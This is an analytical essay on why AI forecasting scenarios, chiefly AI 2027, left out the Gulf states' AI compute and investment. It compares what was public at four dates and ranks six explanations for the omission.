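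Dean also expects the rest of the world's share of compute ownership to fall from 9% to 5% by the end of 2027, because the largest American companies will crowd out smaller buyers. The compute it owns would still grow more than sixfold, from about 0.8 million H100-equivalents to 5 million. Epoch puts Stargate UAE's first 200 MW at 253,000 H100-equivalents, about 5% of the 5 million. Gulf owners would have to build several times faster than they have so far to prove Dean wrong by themselves.

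Dean assumes that China used about half of the AI compute owned in the rest of the world at the end of 2024, because so much of it was in Malaysia and Singapore. He suspects that Chinese companies rented some of those chips and smuggled others into China. He had therefore noticed that a chip can be in one country, belong to a company in another and be used by a company in a third. American officials had worried about this when they extended the licensing rules to the Gulf in 2023.

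Dean's two ways of dividing compute, by owner and by user, nonetheless can't show a Gulf hub, however large it becomes. Epoch thinks G42 will probably own the chips at Stargate UAE, so they would count towards the rest of the world by owner and towards OpenAI by user. Amazon's data centres in the UAE count towards Amazon by owner, and their local customers count towards the rest of the world by user. Adding a row for the Gulf wouldn't solve this, because most of the computing there belongs to Americans, serves them or both. Dean would also need to divide compute by the country where the chips are, and his only figure of that kind is the 50 GW for the United States.

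Alexander quotes the AI Futures Project's estimate of about 15 GW of American AI compute at the start of 2026, but Dean's table gives 15 GW for the whole world in 2025. If Dean's figure is better, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi equals about 1.3% of the world's total at that time, not just of America's.

The treaty in the slowdown ending, like the scenario's counting, covers only the United States and China. An appendix describes how the two countries might verify an agreement by registering all their advanced chips with each other. It allows for each side hiding a few clusters, and gives the example of a hidden cluster with 5% of the earlier compute. It doesn't discuss chips in other countries, which neither government would register unless it counted hardware that its companies own abroad.

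### Failing to foresee or failing to include

Kokotajlo and colleagues at most failed to foresee the largest Gulf projects and the war. Their scenario was already out when the campus, Stargate UAE and Humain became public in May 2025, and the war came almost a year after publication. They did list a war in the region among the possible distractions.

The scenario writers' general forecasting was good, and they got the scale of the boom about right, so it is hard to blame carelessness for leaving out the Gulf. Dean expected the world to spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026. Early that year, four American companies planned to spend $650 billion between them, though some of that was for things other than AI.

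The criticism that the Gulf was left out applies to what was already public in April 2025, such as G42, MGX and Washington's limits on chip sales to the region. The most relevant fact is MGX's stake in OpenAI, because Dean's 2027 figures assume for illustration that OpenAI is the leading company. The real company standing in for OpenBrain therefore already had an Abu Dhabi shareholder.

A writer who took American law at face value in April 2025 had good grounds to treat the Gulf as minor. MGX held a small stake, and the Diffusion Rule usually limited the UAE to about 50,000 H100s, or 0.05% of the 100 million H100-equivalents that Dean expected to exist by the end of 2027. The better criticism of the omission is that the writers didn't state this judgement. Apart from the half-sentence about irrelevance in 2028, a reader can't tell whether they dismissed the region or never considered it.

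Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* against building the largest American AI clusters in Middle Eastern dictatorships, partly because their governments might seize them. *AI 2027* links to other parts of the essay twice, once on Chinese spying and once on the plan to muddle through with AI safety. Its writers had therefore very probably come across the idea of Gulf clusters, and they more likely left it out by choice than by oversight.

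### Other scenarios

Aschenbrenner's warning also counts against the claim that AI scenarios ignored the Gulf. His essay is more an argument than a story, but it describes a possible future in some detail. He described the Gulf as a dangerous place to put American chips and thought its governments capable of acting on their own. On that point he gave the region a larger role than Kokotajlo and colleagues did ten months later, although they had more evidence of its ambitions.

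A scenario written before 2023 deserves more leniency if it left out the Gulf. The AI Futures Project credits Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, with anticipating chatbots, $100 million training runs and sweeping controls on chip exports. But even someone who predicted the controls had little reason in 2021 to expect that they would reach the Gulf, or that Washington would later trade chip licences there for investment. Omitting the Gulf at that time would be at most a failure of foresight.

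Scenarios written after May 2025, unlike earlier ones, should include the campus or explain why they don't, because by then it had been on front pages around the world. A writer could justify leaving it out by pointing to how little of it existed at the end of 2026.

This section closely examines one scenario by five writers and compares it with one essay by an author they had read. Both are in English and cover AI mainly from a US perspective. They can't show what scenario writers in general did, and a scenario written in Arabic for a Gulf ministry would probably give the region a much larger part. They do show that not all writers with similar expectations about AI left the Gulf out.

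## What could be known about the Gulf, and when

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about American AI clusters in the Gulf, almost a year before the UAE and the United States announced one. How much earlier a writer could have foreseen them depends on which of three developments the writer needed to know about, since these became public years apart. Gulf rulers wanted their countries to lead in AI, and they had money and energy to spare. AI companies came to need sites so large that American power supplies were a problem. The chip bargain with Washington came last, in May 2025.

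To judge fairly what forecasters could have known about the Gulf, this section uses only evidence that was already public at each of four dates. The first is early 2021, because Kokotajlo wrote his first scenario that year. The second is the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The third is mid-2024, when Aschenbrenner published his essay, and the last is 3 April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared.

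### Early 2021: two plans among about fifty

On 19 October 2017 the UAE named 27-year-old Omar Al Olama its minister for AI, the first in the world. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Minister for AI appointed in the UAE*, the ruler of Dubai called AI the next big revolution of our time. Alexander recalls that some people mocked the appointment as premature.

The *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, a government text from about 2018, describes how the country hoped to become one of the leading AI nations by 2031 and gain up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth. The government planned to do this mainly by using AI, with energy, transport, tourism, healthcare and cybersecurity as priority sectors, and it wanted foreign companies to try out new products in the country. The infrastructure objective covers sharing and protecting data, and none of the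 eight objectives is about chips or electricity.

The strategy cites a market forecast that AI spending in the Middle East and Africa would reach about 420 million dirhams ($114 million) a year by 2021. That is less than half a percent of the $30 billion that Reuters later reported as the cost of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, SDAIA, published its *National Strategy for Data & AI* in October 2020. The strategy sets out the ambition to make the kingdom a "global hub" and lists the Public Investment Fund among the country's strengths. Its targets for 2030 include about 20,000 specialists and experts, 300 start-ups and 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment, but no figure for chips, data centres or power. The investment planned for the whole decade was two thirds of the cost of that first Abu Dhabi gigawatt. Officials did not expect to build a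 globally competitive AI industry until after 2030.

Albright Stonebridge Group's *Saudi Arabia Unveils National Strategy for Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a note by an advisory firm, summarised the plan's investment target the same month. A scenario writer in early 2021 could therefore have learned about Gulf ambitions from an hour's reading.

But many other countries had similar ambitions. SDAIA counted around 50 governments that had written a national AI strategy or were working on one. By March 2025, OECD.AI's database *National AI policies & strategies* (2021, since updated) covered policies from 69 countries and territories plus the European Union. Most of these plans have not led to much computing capacity, though many governments never aimed to build large-scale compute. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that such compute is still concentrated in a few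 countries.

If, say, five of the 50 countries in the Saudi count eventually became major hosts of AI compute, a forecaster who knew only that a country had a strategy should have given it a 10% chance of becoming one. A forecaster who also looked for spare money, cheap energy and a government that could build quickly would have ranked the Gulf states near the top.

Even this method would have gone wrong for Kuwait, which had much the same resources as its neighbours but fell far behind. Alexander attributes this partly to how much attention its leaders gave AI. In 2021, outsiders could look up a sovereign wealth fund's assets, but they had no good way to measure a ruler's commitment. Alexander also thinks the early scepticism about Gulf technology plans was understandable, even though a 2008 Qatari plan and others like it led to real investment in digital government, undersea cables and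 data centres.

### End of 2022: few reasons to build abroad

In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and at the end of November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both events later mattered to the Gulf, though neither seemed to be about it at the time. The Gulf already had some of the things an AI hub needs. Abu Dhabi had founded a graduate university devoted to AI in 2019, and Amazon had opened the region's first very large cloud data centre in Bahrain the same year. But data centres were far smaller then and mostly handled internet traffic and ordinary cloud services.

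A writer could already have expected AI training to become much more expensive, as Kokotajlo did in his 2021 scenario, where training runs cost $100 million. An American technology company can pay that from its own profits and easily get the few megawatts such a run needs at home. The Gulf's money and electricity become valuable to American companies only when a site costs tens of billions of dollars and draws as much power as a city. To predict a campus in Abu Dhabi from the trends of 2022, a writer had to expect costs to rise several hundredfold and electricity to run short in the United States, and then guess that Washington would allow the chip exports.

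### Mid-2024: chips, money and a warning

The Gulf's interest in chips became public in August 2023, when the Financial Times reported that Saudi Arabia and the UAE were buying thousands of them. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary of the report, a Saudi university had ordered at least 3,000 Nvidia H100s at about $40,000 each, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had trained its Falcon language model on 384 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. The Saudi order cost around $120 million, slightly more than the UAE's strategists had expected the Middle East and Africa to spend on AI in all of 2021.

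These purchases were evidence of serious intent, but not of plans for anything near a 5 GW campus. Running 3,000 H100s takes roughly 4 MW, and the chips used to train Falcon needed less than half a megawatt.

The reports also suggested a different outcome from the one that followed. OODA Loop quotes a person familiar with Abu Dhabi's thinking, who told the Financial Times that the UAE wanted its own computing power to "not be dependent on the Chinese or the Americans". A writer who took this at face value would have imagined the UAE owning its chips and training its own models. Less than two years later, Abu Dhabi agreed to host computers mainly for American companies. *AI Ambitions of the Gulf States*, a survey by the Riyadh research institute Rasanah, describes Saudi work with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud alongside the larger partnerships with American firms, so it was also reasonable to imagine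 Chinese data centres in the Gulf, or a region that kept buying from both sides.

By the middle of 2024, though, several signs pointed to the United States. In October 2023 Washington had begun requiring licences for Gulf chip purchases, which showed that American officials took the region seriously as a destination for chips, if only as a risk. In the spring of 2024 Abu Dhabi set up MGX and Microsoft bought a stake in G42. In May Qatar announced $2.47 billion in incentives for AI and digital technology, according to Rasanah.

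Warnings about the region had begun by then. Report's *Saudi Arabia, UAE race to buy Nvidia chips to develop AI* (2023), another summary of the Financial Times article, mentions concern that autocratic Gulf leaders might misuse AI. Aschenbrenner worried about American technology being based in the Gulf, which is closer to what happened. He could raise this concern in June 2024 because he expected clusters so large that American companies would struggle to power them at home.

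### 3 April 2025: money flowing the other way

By the spring of 2025 the scale of AI spending was clear. In January OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, with MGX among the initial investors. In March McKinsey estimated that the world might need to spend $5.2 trillion by 2030 to meet demand for AI computing. Even so, Alexander notes that the four hyperscalers' spending plans for 2026 were more than double what analysts had expected a year earlier.

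The Gulf's role was also public, but mostly as a source of money for projects in the United States. MGX had held OpenAI shares since October 2024. In January 2025 OpenAI published an economic blueprint that, according to Fortune (2025), urged American policymakers to welcome investment from the Middle East. In March ADQ, another Abu Dhabi state fund, formed a partnership that planned to put up to $12.5 billion into power for American data centres. Anyone who extended these trends would have correctly predicted more Emirati money in Texas, but not the American computers in Abu Dhabi announced in May.

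The Gulf's own data centres showed little sign of that. Alexander cites an industry association's count of around 1 GW installed or under construction across all six states at the end of 2024, most of it for conventional cloud services. About 40% of this was in the UAE, so the planned 5 GW campus was more than 12 times as large as everything the country had installed or under construction.

American law was also an obstacle, because the Diffusion Rule, which would limit chip sales to the UAE, was due to take effect in May 2025. For the campus to happen, Trump had to win the 2024 election, his administration had to abandon the limits, and the two governments had to agree on a very large project soon afterwards. If a careful forecaster in mid-2024 had put these chances at 50%, 40% and 30%, each given the ones before it, the chance of all three would have been 6%, rising to 12% after the election.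 These numbers are only illustrative and ignore other routes to a deal, but someone could have thought hard about the Gulf and still judged a bargain of this size unlikely within a year.

People who followed AI closely did find the May announcements surprising. In one online discussion, a commenter had always thought it outlandish that an animated science-fiction film put the first AI city in the Middle East, and wondered who first had the idea of building there. Someone replied that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the idea publicly in February 2024. It could have been public for more than a year without reaching people who would have cared about it.

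On 13 May, Fortune quoted an expert who was more worried than surprised. She feared that Gulf governments with energy, capital and few regulatory obstacles would eventually stop needing the United States, and she wanted Washington to use its leverage while it still had it. One exchange and one interview are weak evidence of what informed people thought. In 2026, Alexander still thought readers might find the Gulf's role surprising because they associated the region with oil and gas.

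### Why the signs look clearer now

The 2017 ministry looks like an early clue to anyone who knows about the 2025 campus, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes was. Students who didn't know the result gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%. Those who were also told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and he repeated the experiment with other stories. In all 24 comparisons, students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average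 of 10.8 percentage points.

Knowing the result also changed which facts looked important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who read the account in Hebrew without a result rated this fact's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale, but students who believed that the British had won rated it at 5.78. Readers who know about the Abu Dhabi campus probably see the AI minister as more important for the same reason, and would hardly remember him if the UAE's plans had failed.

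Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the result, but this did little to correct the error. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In his last experiment, students guessed what other students who didn't know the result had answered, and they overestimated by 8.7 points. Critics of a scenario face the same task when they judge what its writers should have expected.

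Later replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, tested 890 people and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a combined effect of only 0.12. Both teams repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. So the bias may be much weaker than Fischhoff's results with students suggested, at least for short texts about events that mean nothing to the reader.

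His figures still give a rough idea of how far off a critic's judgement could be. On average, telling students an outcome about doubled the odds they gave it. If a critic now feels that a writer in mid-2024 should have given a Gulf campus a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3), halving the odds gives 1 to 3, or 25%. If the weaker replications are closer to the truth, the correction should be smaller.

Defenders of scenario writers can also make too much of hindsight bias. Because it distorts judgements about how likely something was, it is a good defence against the charge that writers failed to foresee an event. It is a poor defence against the charge that they left out facts already on the public record, such as MGX's stake in OpenAI.

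### A verdict for each date

The table sorts the parts of the Gulf's rise by how visible they were.

| | Early 2021 | End of 2022 | Mid-2024 | 3 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition to lead in AI | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Money and cheap energy | Public | Public | Public | Public |
| Demand for very large sites | Little sign | Predictable only from steep growth in costs | Predictable from trends | Public |
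| Gulf state money in leading American AI companies | Little sign | Little sign | Likely, with MGX already set up | Public |
| American compute on a large scale in the Gulf | No clear sign | No clear sign | A public warning | Possible, but against the rules then due to take effect |

Leaving out the Gulf was reasonable in early 2021. A very careful writer might have named the UAE and Saudi Arabia among a dozen or so rich countries that could matter later, but no public information singled them out as places to put American computers.

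At the end of 2022, it was still reasonable for AI scenarios to leave out the Gulf. Someone who expected training costs to rise several hundredfold could have asked where the power and money would come from, and the Gulf is an obvious answer. But few people would have had the confidence to build a scenario around it.

In mid-2024, a writer discussing where AI companies would build their largest clusters should have considered the Gulf, because Aschenbrenner had already done so and the companies' need for power was growing. The writer could fairly have concluded that Washington would probably forbid building there. Predicting a 5 GW campus, or the bargain that made it possible, would have taken luck as well as skill.

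By 3 April 2025, Abu Dhabi's part in OpenAI and Stargate was already public, though it would be unfair to expect a writer to have foreseen the May deals.

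## Why scenario writers left the Gulf out

*AI 2027* leaves out the Gulf states, and there appears to be no public explanation of why. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, answered readers on the AI Futures Project blog after publication, but nobody in that thread mentions the Gulf. Any explanation is therefore an inference from what he and his co-authors said about other subjects, such as compute, energy, China and their own method.

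A good explanation should also account for two facts. Taiwan appears in the story despite having no leading AI company, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected much the same from AI as Kokotajlo, did write about the Gulf. An explanation that would also have excluded Taiwan, or that applies equally to Aschenbrenner, is therefore incomplete.

### A race with two runners

Kokotajlo and colleagues build their plot on a close race. The committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4 is hard mainly because the Chinese project is only two months behind, and a pause might give it the lead. A country that can't win the race doesn't change that pressure, so it has no role in the plot.

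Other exercises also focus on the United States and China. *Infinite Potential*, from the American research organisation RAND, covers six runs of a crisis game called Two Moonshots. Players advise the US president after learning that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach, within 12 months, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. A leading American company then claims to have achieved AGI and asks for government support. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents two scenarios about competition between the United States and China, although the company released it a year after the UAE and Washington unveiled their campus. Both organisations chose that contest as their subject, so the papers are evidence that the framing is common, not that either organisation made a mistake.

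Scenario writers may have left the Gulf out partly to keep their stories entertaining. *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a critical essay, complains about the amount of "techno-thriller content" on the Chinese threat and suggests that one author's rewriting to make the text more entertaining may be the cause. A rival that steals the leader's best model suits a thriller better than a Gulf state that rents the leader data center space.

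This framing also puts third countries on one side or the other. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a follow-up to the scenario, places the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC "within the US sphere of influence" because its equipment comes from America and its allies. Once a country is assigned to a side, the writer doesn't have to work out what it would decide for itself. The Gulf monarchies are harder to place. Anthropic, for example, wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, but Saudi Arabia and the UAE are both authoritarian and close American partners. A writer who divides the world this way would have to explain where they fit. That is a reason to leave out the Gulf that wouldn't apply to Canada, though no author has said that it mattered.

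The two-country framing is partly accurate, though. Justin Alexander, who objects to the narrative of a two-country race, concedes that companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek are well ahead in many ways. Writers who use the framing can also still include other countries. Russia, Britain and Taiwan all get at least a small part in *AI 2027*, and Aschenbrenner wrote about the Gulf even though he worried about China too.

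Even *AI 2027 Response*, a forum post that objects to the scenario's "primarily bipolar world", leaves out the Gulf. The neglected players it lists are the AI companies Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, and possibly xAI and France's Mistral. Dropping the two-power framing would therefore not have been enough to bring the Gulf in. The framing partly explains the omission, but it better explains why a scenario would give the Gulf a small role than why it would give it none.

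### Chips counted by owner

If a writer counts compute by the nationality of its owner, an Amazon data centre in the UAE adds to the American total and the UAE does not appear in the count. In his compute supplement to the scenario, Dean counts by owner and by user, and hardly at all by location.

He explains in a note that he designed the categories to illustrate the actors he thought most relevant, and they cover the whole world only because each list ends with "rest of the world". He expects that group's share of ownership to shrink for much the same reasons as the share of smaller American providers, which have slightly weaker economic incentives to expand than the largest ones. That reasoning probably fits a hosting company in Frankfurt or Osaka better than a Gulf state fund, because a government that wants to prepare for the end of oil, or to win favour in Washington, may keep buying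 chips when the returns look poor.

The wider team also mixed different ways of counting chips. *Why America Wins* puts the American share of advanced chips in 2024 at about 75%, China's at 15% and everyone else's at 10%, and expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. It doesn't specify whether the shares are by owner, user or location. The 75% matches neither of Dean's American shares for that year, which are 82% by owner and 68% by user. A footnote adds that a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers agrees with this "geographical breakdown", as though a chip's owner and its location were the same.

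In 2025 the difference hardly mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. This is close to the team's 75%, so a column for location would have added little. The Gulf's data centres mostly ran ordinary cloud services, so the region's share of AI compute would have been close to zero.

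Dean also noticed hosted compute when he had a reason to look for it, such as Chinese use of chips in Malaysia and Singapore. Counting compute by owner is therefore a weak explanation for leaving out the Gulf in April 2025, although it could hide the Gulf later. Someone who reused his categories in 2030 would count no compute in Abu Dhabi, even if 5 GW of American computers were running there.

### Power, sites and money at home

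AI companies go abroad for what they can't get at home. In *AI 2027*, they can get everything they need in the United States except the chips made in Taiwan, so the Gulf states have nothing to offer them.

*Why America Wins* covers energy briefly. It grants that China has a big advantage in energy but argues that the need for power follows from the need for chips, and that the United States can probably find enough power to avoid a bottleneck. It calls energy "not a big obstacle" before 2029. Dean supports this with a forecast that AI will draw 50 GW in the United States at the end of 2027, about 3.5% of the country's generating capacity.

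The percentage makes the task look easier than it is. Dean expects American capacity to grow by 70 GW, from 1,280 GW to 1,350 GW. He estimates that AI needed about 9 GW worldwide in 2024, so its American demand would have to grow by more than 40 GW. By his numbers, AI would take well over half of the new capacity, in competition with every other new customer. The forecast isn't impossible, because existing power stations have some spare capacity for much of the year. In the comment thread, a reader who works on energy consumption asked the team where all this electricity would come from, and nobody answered him there.

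Dean's leading company barely needs outside investors such as sovereign wealth funds either. He expects its revenue to rise from $14 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2027, while its yearly compute costs rise from $16 billion to $100 billion. In his forecast, revenue covers all of its compute costs from 2026 onwards.

Real companies made much larger promises. According to Justin Alexander, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in November 2025 that his company had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres, ten times the revenue Dean expected the leading company to earn in 2027. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, the blog of the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander, objected that the analysis seemed to assume trillions of dollars of risk capital, and asked what would happen if the funding dried up. The Gulf could have been part of the answer, since Justin Alexander puts the region's capital outflows in 2024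 at $313 billion, nearly half of what the four biggest American spenders planned to invest in 2026.

Still, the assumption has held up fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment estimates 2026 spending by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP, and finds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries. It also calls the American lead fragile, because grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition increasingly constrain it while Gulf states advertise their energy and capital. The scenario writers were therefore mostly right about 2025 and 2026, but their assumption is more doubtful for 2027 and later, when their story reaches its climax.

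Short timelines make the assumption easier to defend. The committee in the story votes in October 2027, three months before Epoch AI's median date for the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE. The team admits that its energy argument is only as strong as its timelines, and that a breakthrough in the 2030s would favour China. But events in the story happen sooner than the writers themselves expected. In the thread, Kokotajlo gives 2028 as his median year and recalls that colleagues had 2029 or 2030. By those dates, if Epoch is right, the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be running, which would make the Gulf harder to ignore.

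Aschenbrenner's writing is the best evidence for this explanation. He expected clusters so large that American companies would struggle to power them at home, and he wrote about the Gulf. Kokotajlo's team expected America to find the power and left the Gulf out. Two texts can't prove a cause, but of the six explanations, this one best separates the writers who included the region from those who didn't. It is a strong explanation, and most of it is specific to the Gulf, because few other countries combine cheap power, sites and spare capital.

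### Export controls as a wall

A government can use export controls to keep chips away from a rival, or relax them for a third country in return for investment or loyalty. A writer who thinks only of the first use will see Abu Dhabi as one more place where chips are scarce, and won't imagine its rulers bargaining with Washington.

*Why America Wins* treats export controls as a barrier against China. It estimates that they make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and says officials should put enforcing them ahead of Ukraine, Israel, immigration and even national defence. It notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security has a budget of only $200 million, and suggests that a few hundred million dollars would be enough to win the race decisively. The only bargain it raises is a treaty with China on AI development.

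Scott Alexander took a similar position in a later Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. His outline of an American strategy, which he calls skeletal, begins with preserving the country's compute advantage for as long as possible. Whether selling chips to a friendly country fits that goal depends on who uses them.

Specialists in Washington were already thinking of chips as something to offer other countries. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security published a strategy (CNAS, 2025) with three aims: to keep the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies, to keep American and allied compute away from China, and to bring "swing states" (countries that could lean towards either power) closer through technology partnerships. These aims conflict when a swing state wants to host advanced training, which is roughly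 the problem with a large campus in Abu Dhabi. A scenario writer who had started from these aims would quickly have thought of the Gulf.

CNAS wrote after the May deals, but the scenario appeared before them. In April 2025 the Diffusion Rule was about to limit chip sales to the UAE, so treating the controls as a fixed barrier was consistent with the law at the time. There was one precedent for a trade. A year earlier, G42 had turned away from Chinese hardware in the hope of getting American technology. But that deal concerned one company's suppliers, and few people would have taken it as a model for a 5 GW campus.

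The writers also expected officials who took AI more seriously to guard chips more closely. Up to late 2026, the Trump administration treated AI as a strategic priority but still approved several large chip sales to the Gulf and China. Someone who considered only the stakes of AI could easily have missed this, because the officials also wanted investment, allies and export revenue.

A mistaken view of export controls can't explain why the scenarios left out Gulf capital, because MGX needed no chip licence to buy shares in OpenAI. That view explains the missing data centres moderately well. The same explanation applies to other countries that needed American permission, such as India and Malaysia, though none of them had as much to offer in return as the UAE.

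### Where the writers live and who reads them

Scenario writers tend to include the people they hear about and the decisions their readers can influence. Much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place in English, in San Francisco, Washington and London. A team that works there may not think of Gulf officials when it asks what governments will do.

The team did speak mainly to that audience. The early interviews listed in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 Media, Reactions, Criticism* include the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the national security publication Lawfare, and Control AI, a campaign group in London. All work in English and most are American. Scott Alexander writes of "our compute advantage", meaning America's.

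Something similar is true of other exercises. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game for decision-makers. Its players usually represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft, Google and Baidu.

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also suggests that writers tend to favour their own region. In one of its scenarios, AI progress reaches a plateau, American investment stalls and Europe "seizes the moment" with smaller models that run locally. Europe has a much better role than in *AI 2027*. But the scenario's premise also explains this, because countries without huge data centres do better when such data centres stop paying off.

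Scenario writers also learn from earlier scenarios, so if the early AI scenarios left out the Gulf, later ones may have repeated the omission. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, discusses Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario among its predecessors, alongside Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways of the IPCC, the climate panel. Shell's work could have corrected the omission, since the think tank itself notes that resource constraints and power demand matter for advanced AI.

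The evidence against this explanation is stronger. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI in San Francisco and wrote for much the same readers. In his supplement, Dean thanks the compute specialists Lennart Heim, Erich Grunewald and Konstantin Pilz. Heim co-wrote a 2025 study of the UAE's AI sector. The acknowledgments in a CNAS report on global compute list Heim, Grunewald and Dean. Dean was therefore in touch with people who knew about chips in other countries, including at least one who knew the UAE well.

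Washington is also one of the better places to hear about the Gulf. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, treats the UAE as an emerging AI power in its own right. American officials decide who gets the chips, so a scenario that included the Gulf would have been useful to the readers Kokotajlo's team wanted to reach. Location and language may have made the region less vivid to the writers, but they are weak explanations for the omission because they would apply just as well to Indonesia, Brazil or Nigeria.

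### Only the front-runners count

The remaining explanation is that the writers left weaker countries out on purpose because they thought only the leading AI projects would affect the outcome. They came close to giving this reason, but for small competitors in general, not the Gulf specifically.

In the comment thread, a reader objected that the scenario assumes one or two advanced AI models. He expected many competing systems and doubted that Washington would pick one winner. Kokotajlo replied that AI has "pretty strong returns to scale" and that winner-take-all dynamics would intensify as the intelligence explosion begins, the period in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. He said small developers would find it very hard to compete with giant data centres and training runs, so the team's wargames usually include only one leader and a few firms close behind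 it.

A company whose AI is slightly better at research uses it to build the next one, and so improves faster than its rivals. In the August 2027 chapter, China's project is only two months behind, but its AIs speed up research 10-fold and the American ones 25-fold. China makes ten months of progress in a month and still falls further behind. A country with no advanced AI of its own makes one month of progress in that time. Dean adds a second feedback loop, in which the leader earns more, buys more compute and extends its lead. If both loops work as described, a Gulf company with a few hundred megawatts and a good Arabic model can't affect who wins.

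The writers repeatedly asked what would happen next, which led them to roughly the single most likely path. That path leaves out any event with less than a 50% chance of happening. Suppose five independent surprises each have a 30% chance. The most likely path contains none of them, although the chance that at least one happens is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵). A huge chip deal with the UAE would have been such a surprise in April 2025, so a writer using this method would have been right to leave it out, even after considering it carefully.

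*Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" and adds that the scenario's writers know this. It lists events that could disrupt the real course of AI, such as tariffs on chips, a terrorist attack, a superpower's war with its neighbour or a scandal around an important chief executive. Some event of this kind will almost certainly happen, even though no single one is likely enough to include in a scenario of the most likely path.

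Other methods don't have this effect. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting scenarios. An unlikely development can be included in one of the five because it makes a useful contrast. GO-Science updated the set partly because of dramatic shifts in geopolitics since 2023.

Kokotajlo's team also simplified deliberately. They invented one leading company, OpenBrain, and imagined the others as 3 to 9 months behind. In a note, they say they expect more frequent model releases than the story contains but leave out the smaller ones "for brevity". The note also counts a little against simplification as the explanation for the Gulf's absence, because the team disclosed even a change to the release schedule but never mentioned leaving out the Gulf.

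Kokotajlo himself gave a better reason to doubt it. When a software developer from what he called a third-world country asked what he could do, Kokotajlo answered that power was concentrating in the people who run the top three AI companies, and that everyone far from them would become increasingly powerless. But he thought governments, including those of poor countries, probably still had a few years to use what leverage they had to demand concessions, such as an international regime with shared control over the AIs. So he thought countries without a leading AI project could matter for a while. Governments that own shares in the laboratories, or will host their computers, have more of this leverage than most.

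The writers have also become less sure how far the leader is ahead of the rest. In a discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027* on the forum LessWrong, one of them wrote that their wargames don't lump all the followers together. He added that over the previous six months he had come to see the race as closer than he had realised and had moved away from this aspect of the scenario, though he still thought it a reasonable guess. In a close race, extra chips, money or power might decide who comes first, so scenario writers have more reason to include the suppliers.

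The rule that only front-runners count doesn't explain Taiwan, which has no front-runner but appears because American AI depends on its chips. The writers evidently made an exception for a supplier that the leaders couldn't replace. The rule is still the strongest of the six explanations, because the writers' own words support it, it follows from their theory of how AI progress works, and it would exclude a country with no leading AI project whatever else they believed about it.

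### How the six compare

The table ranks the explanations by how much of the omission in *AI 2027* each one probably accounts for.

| Rank | Explanation | Strength | Would it remove other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only the front-runners count | Strong | Yes, nearly all of them |
| 2 | Power, sites and money are available at home | Strong | Few, because few could supply all three |
| 3 | The story needs a leader and a rival | Moderate | Yes, though the Gulf fits neither camp well |
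| 4 | Export controls are a wall | Moderate for data centres, none for investment | Some, such as India and Malaysia |
| 5 | Writers' location, contacts and readers | Weak | Yes, most countries outside the West |
| 6 | Chips counted by owner | Weak in April 2025 | Only those that host foreign computers, such as Malaysia |

The two main reasons reinforce each other. A writer who follows only the front-runners leaves out the UAE as a contender, and one who thinks America has enough power and money leaves it out as a supplier too. If the writers had changed only their view on energy, Abu Dhabi might have got a line or two, as Taiwan did. If they had kept that view but followed every country with an AI strategy, it would have been one of dozens with a small role.

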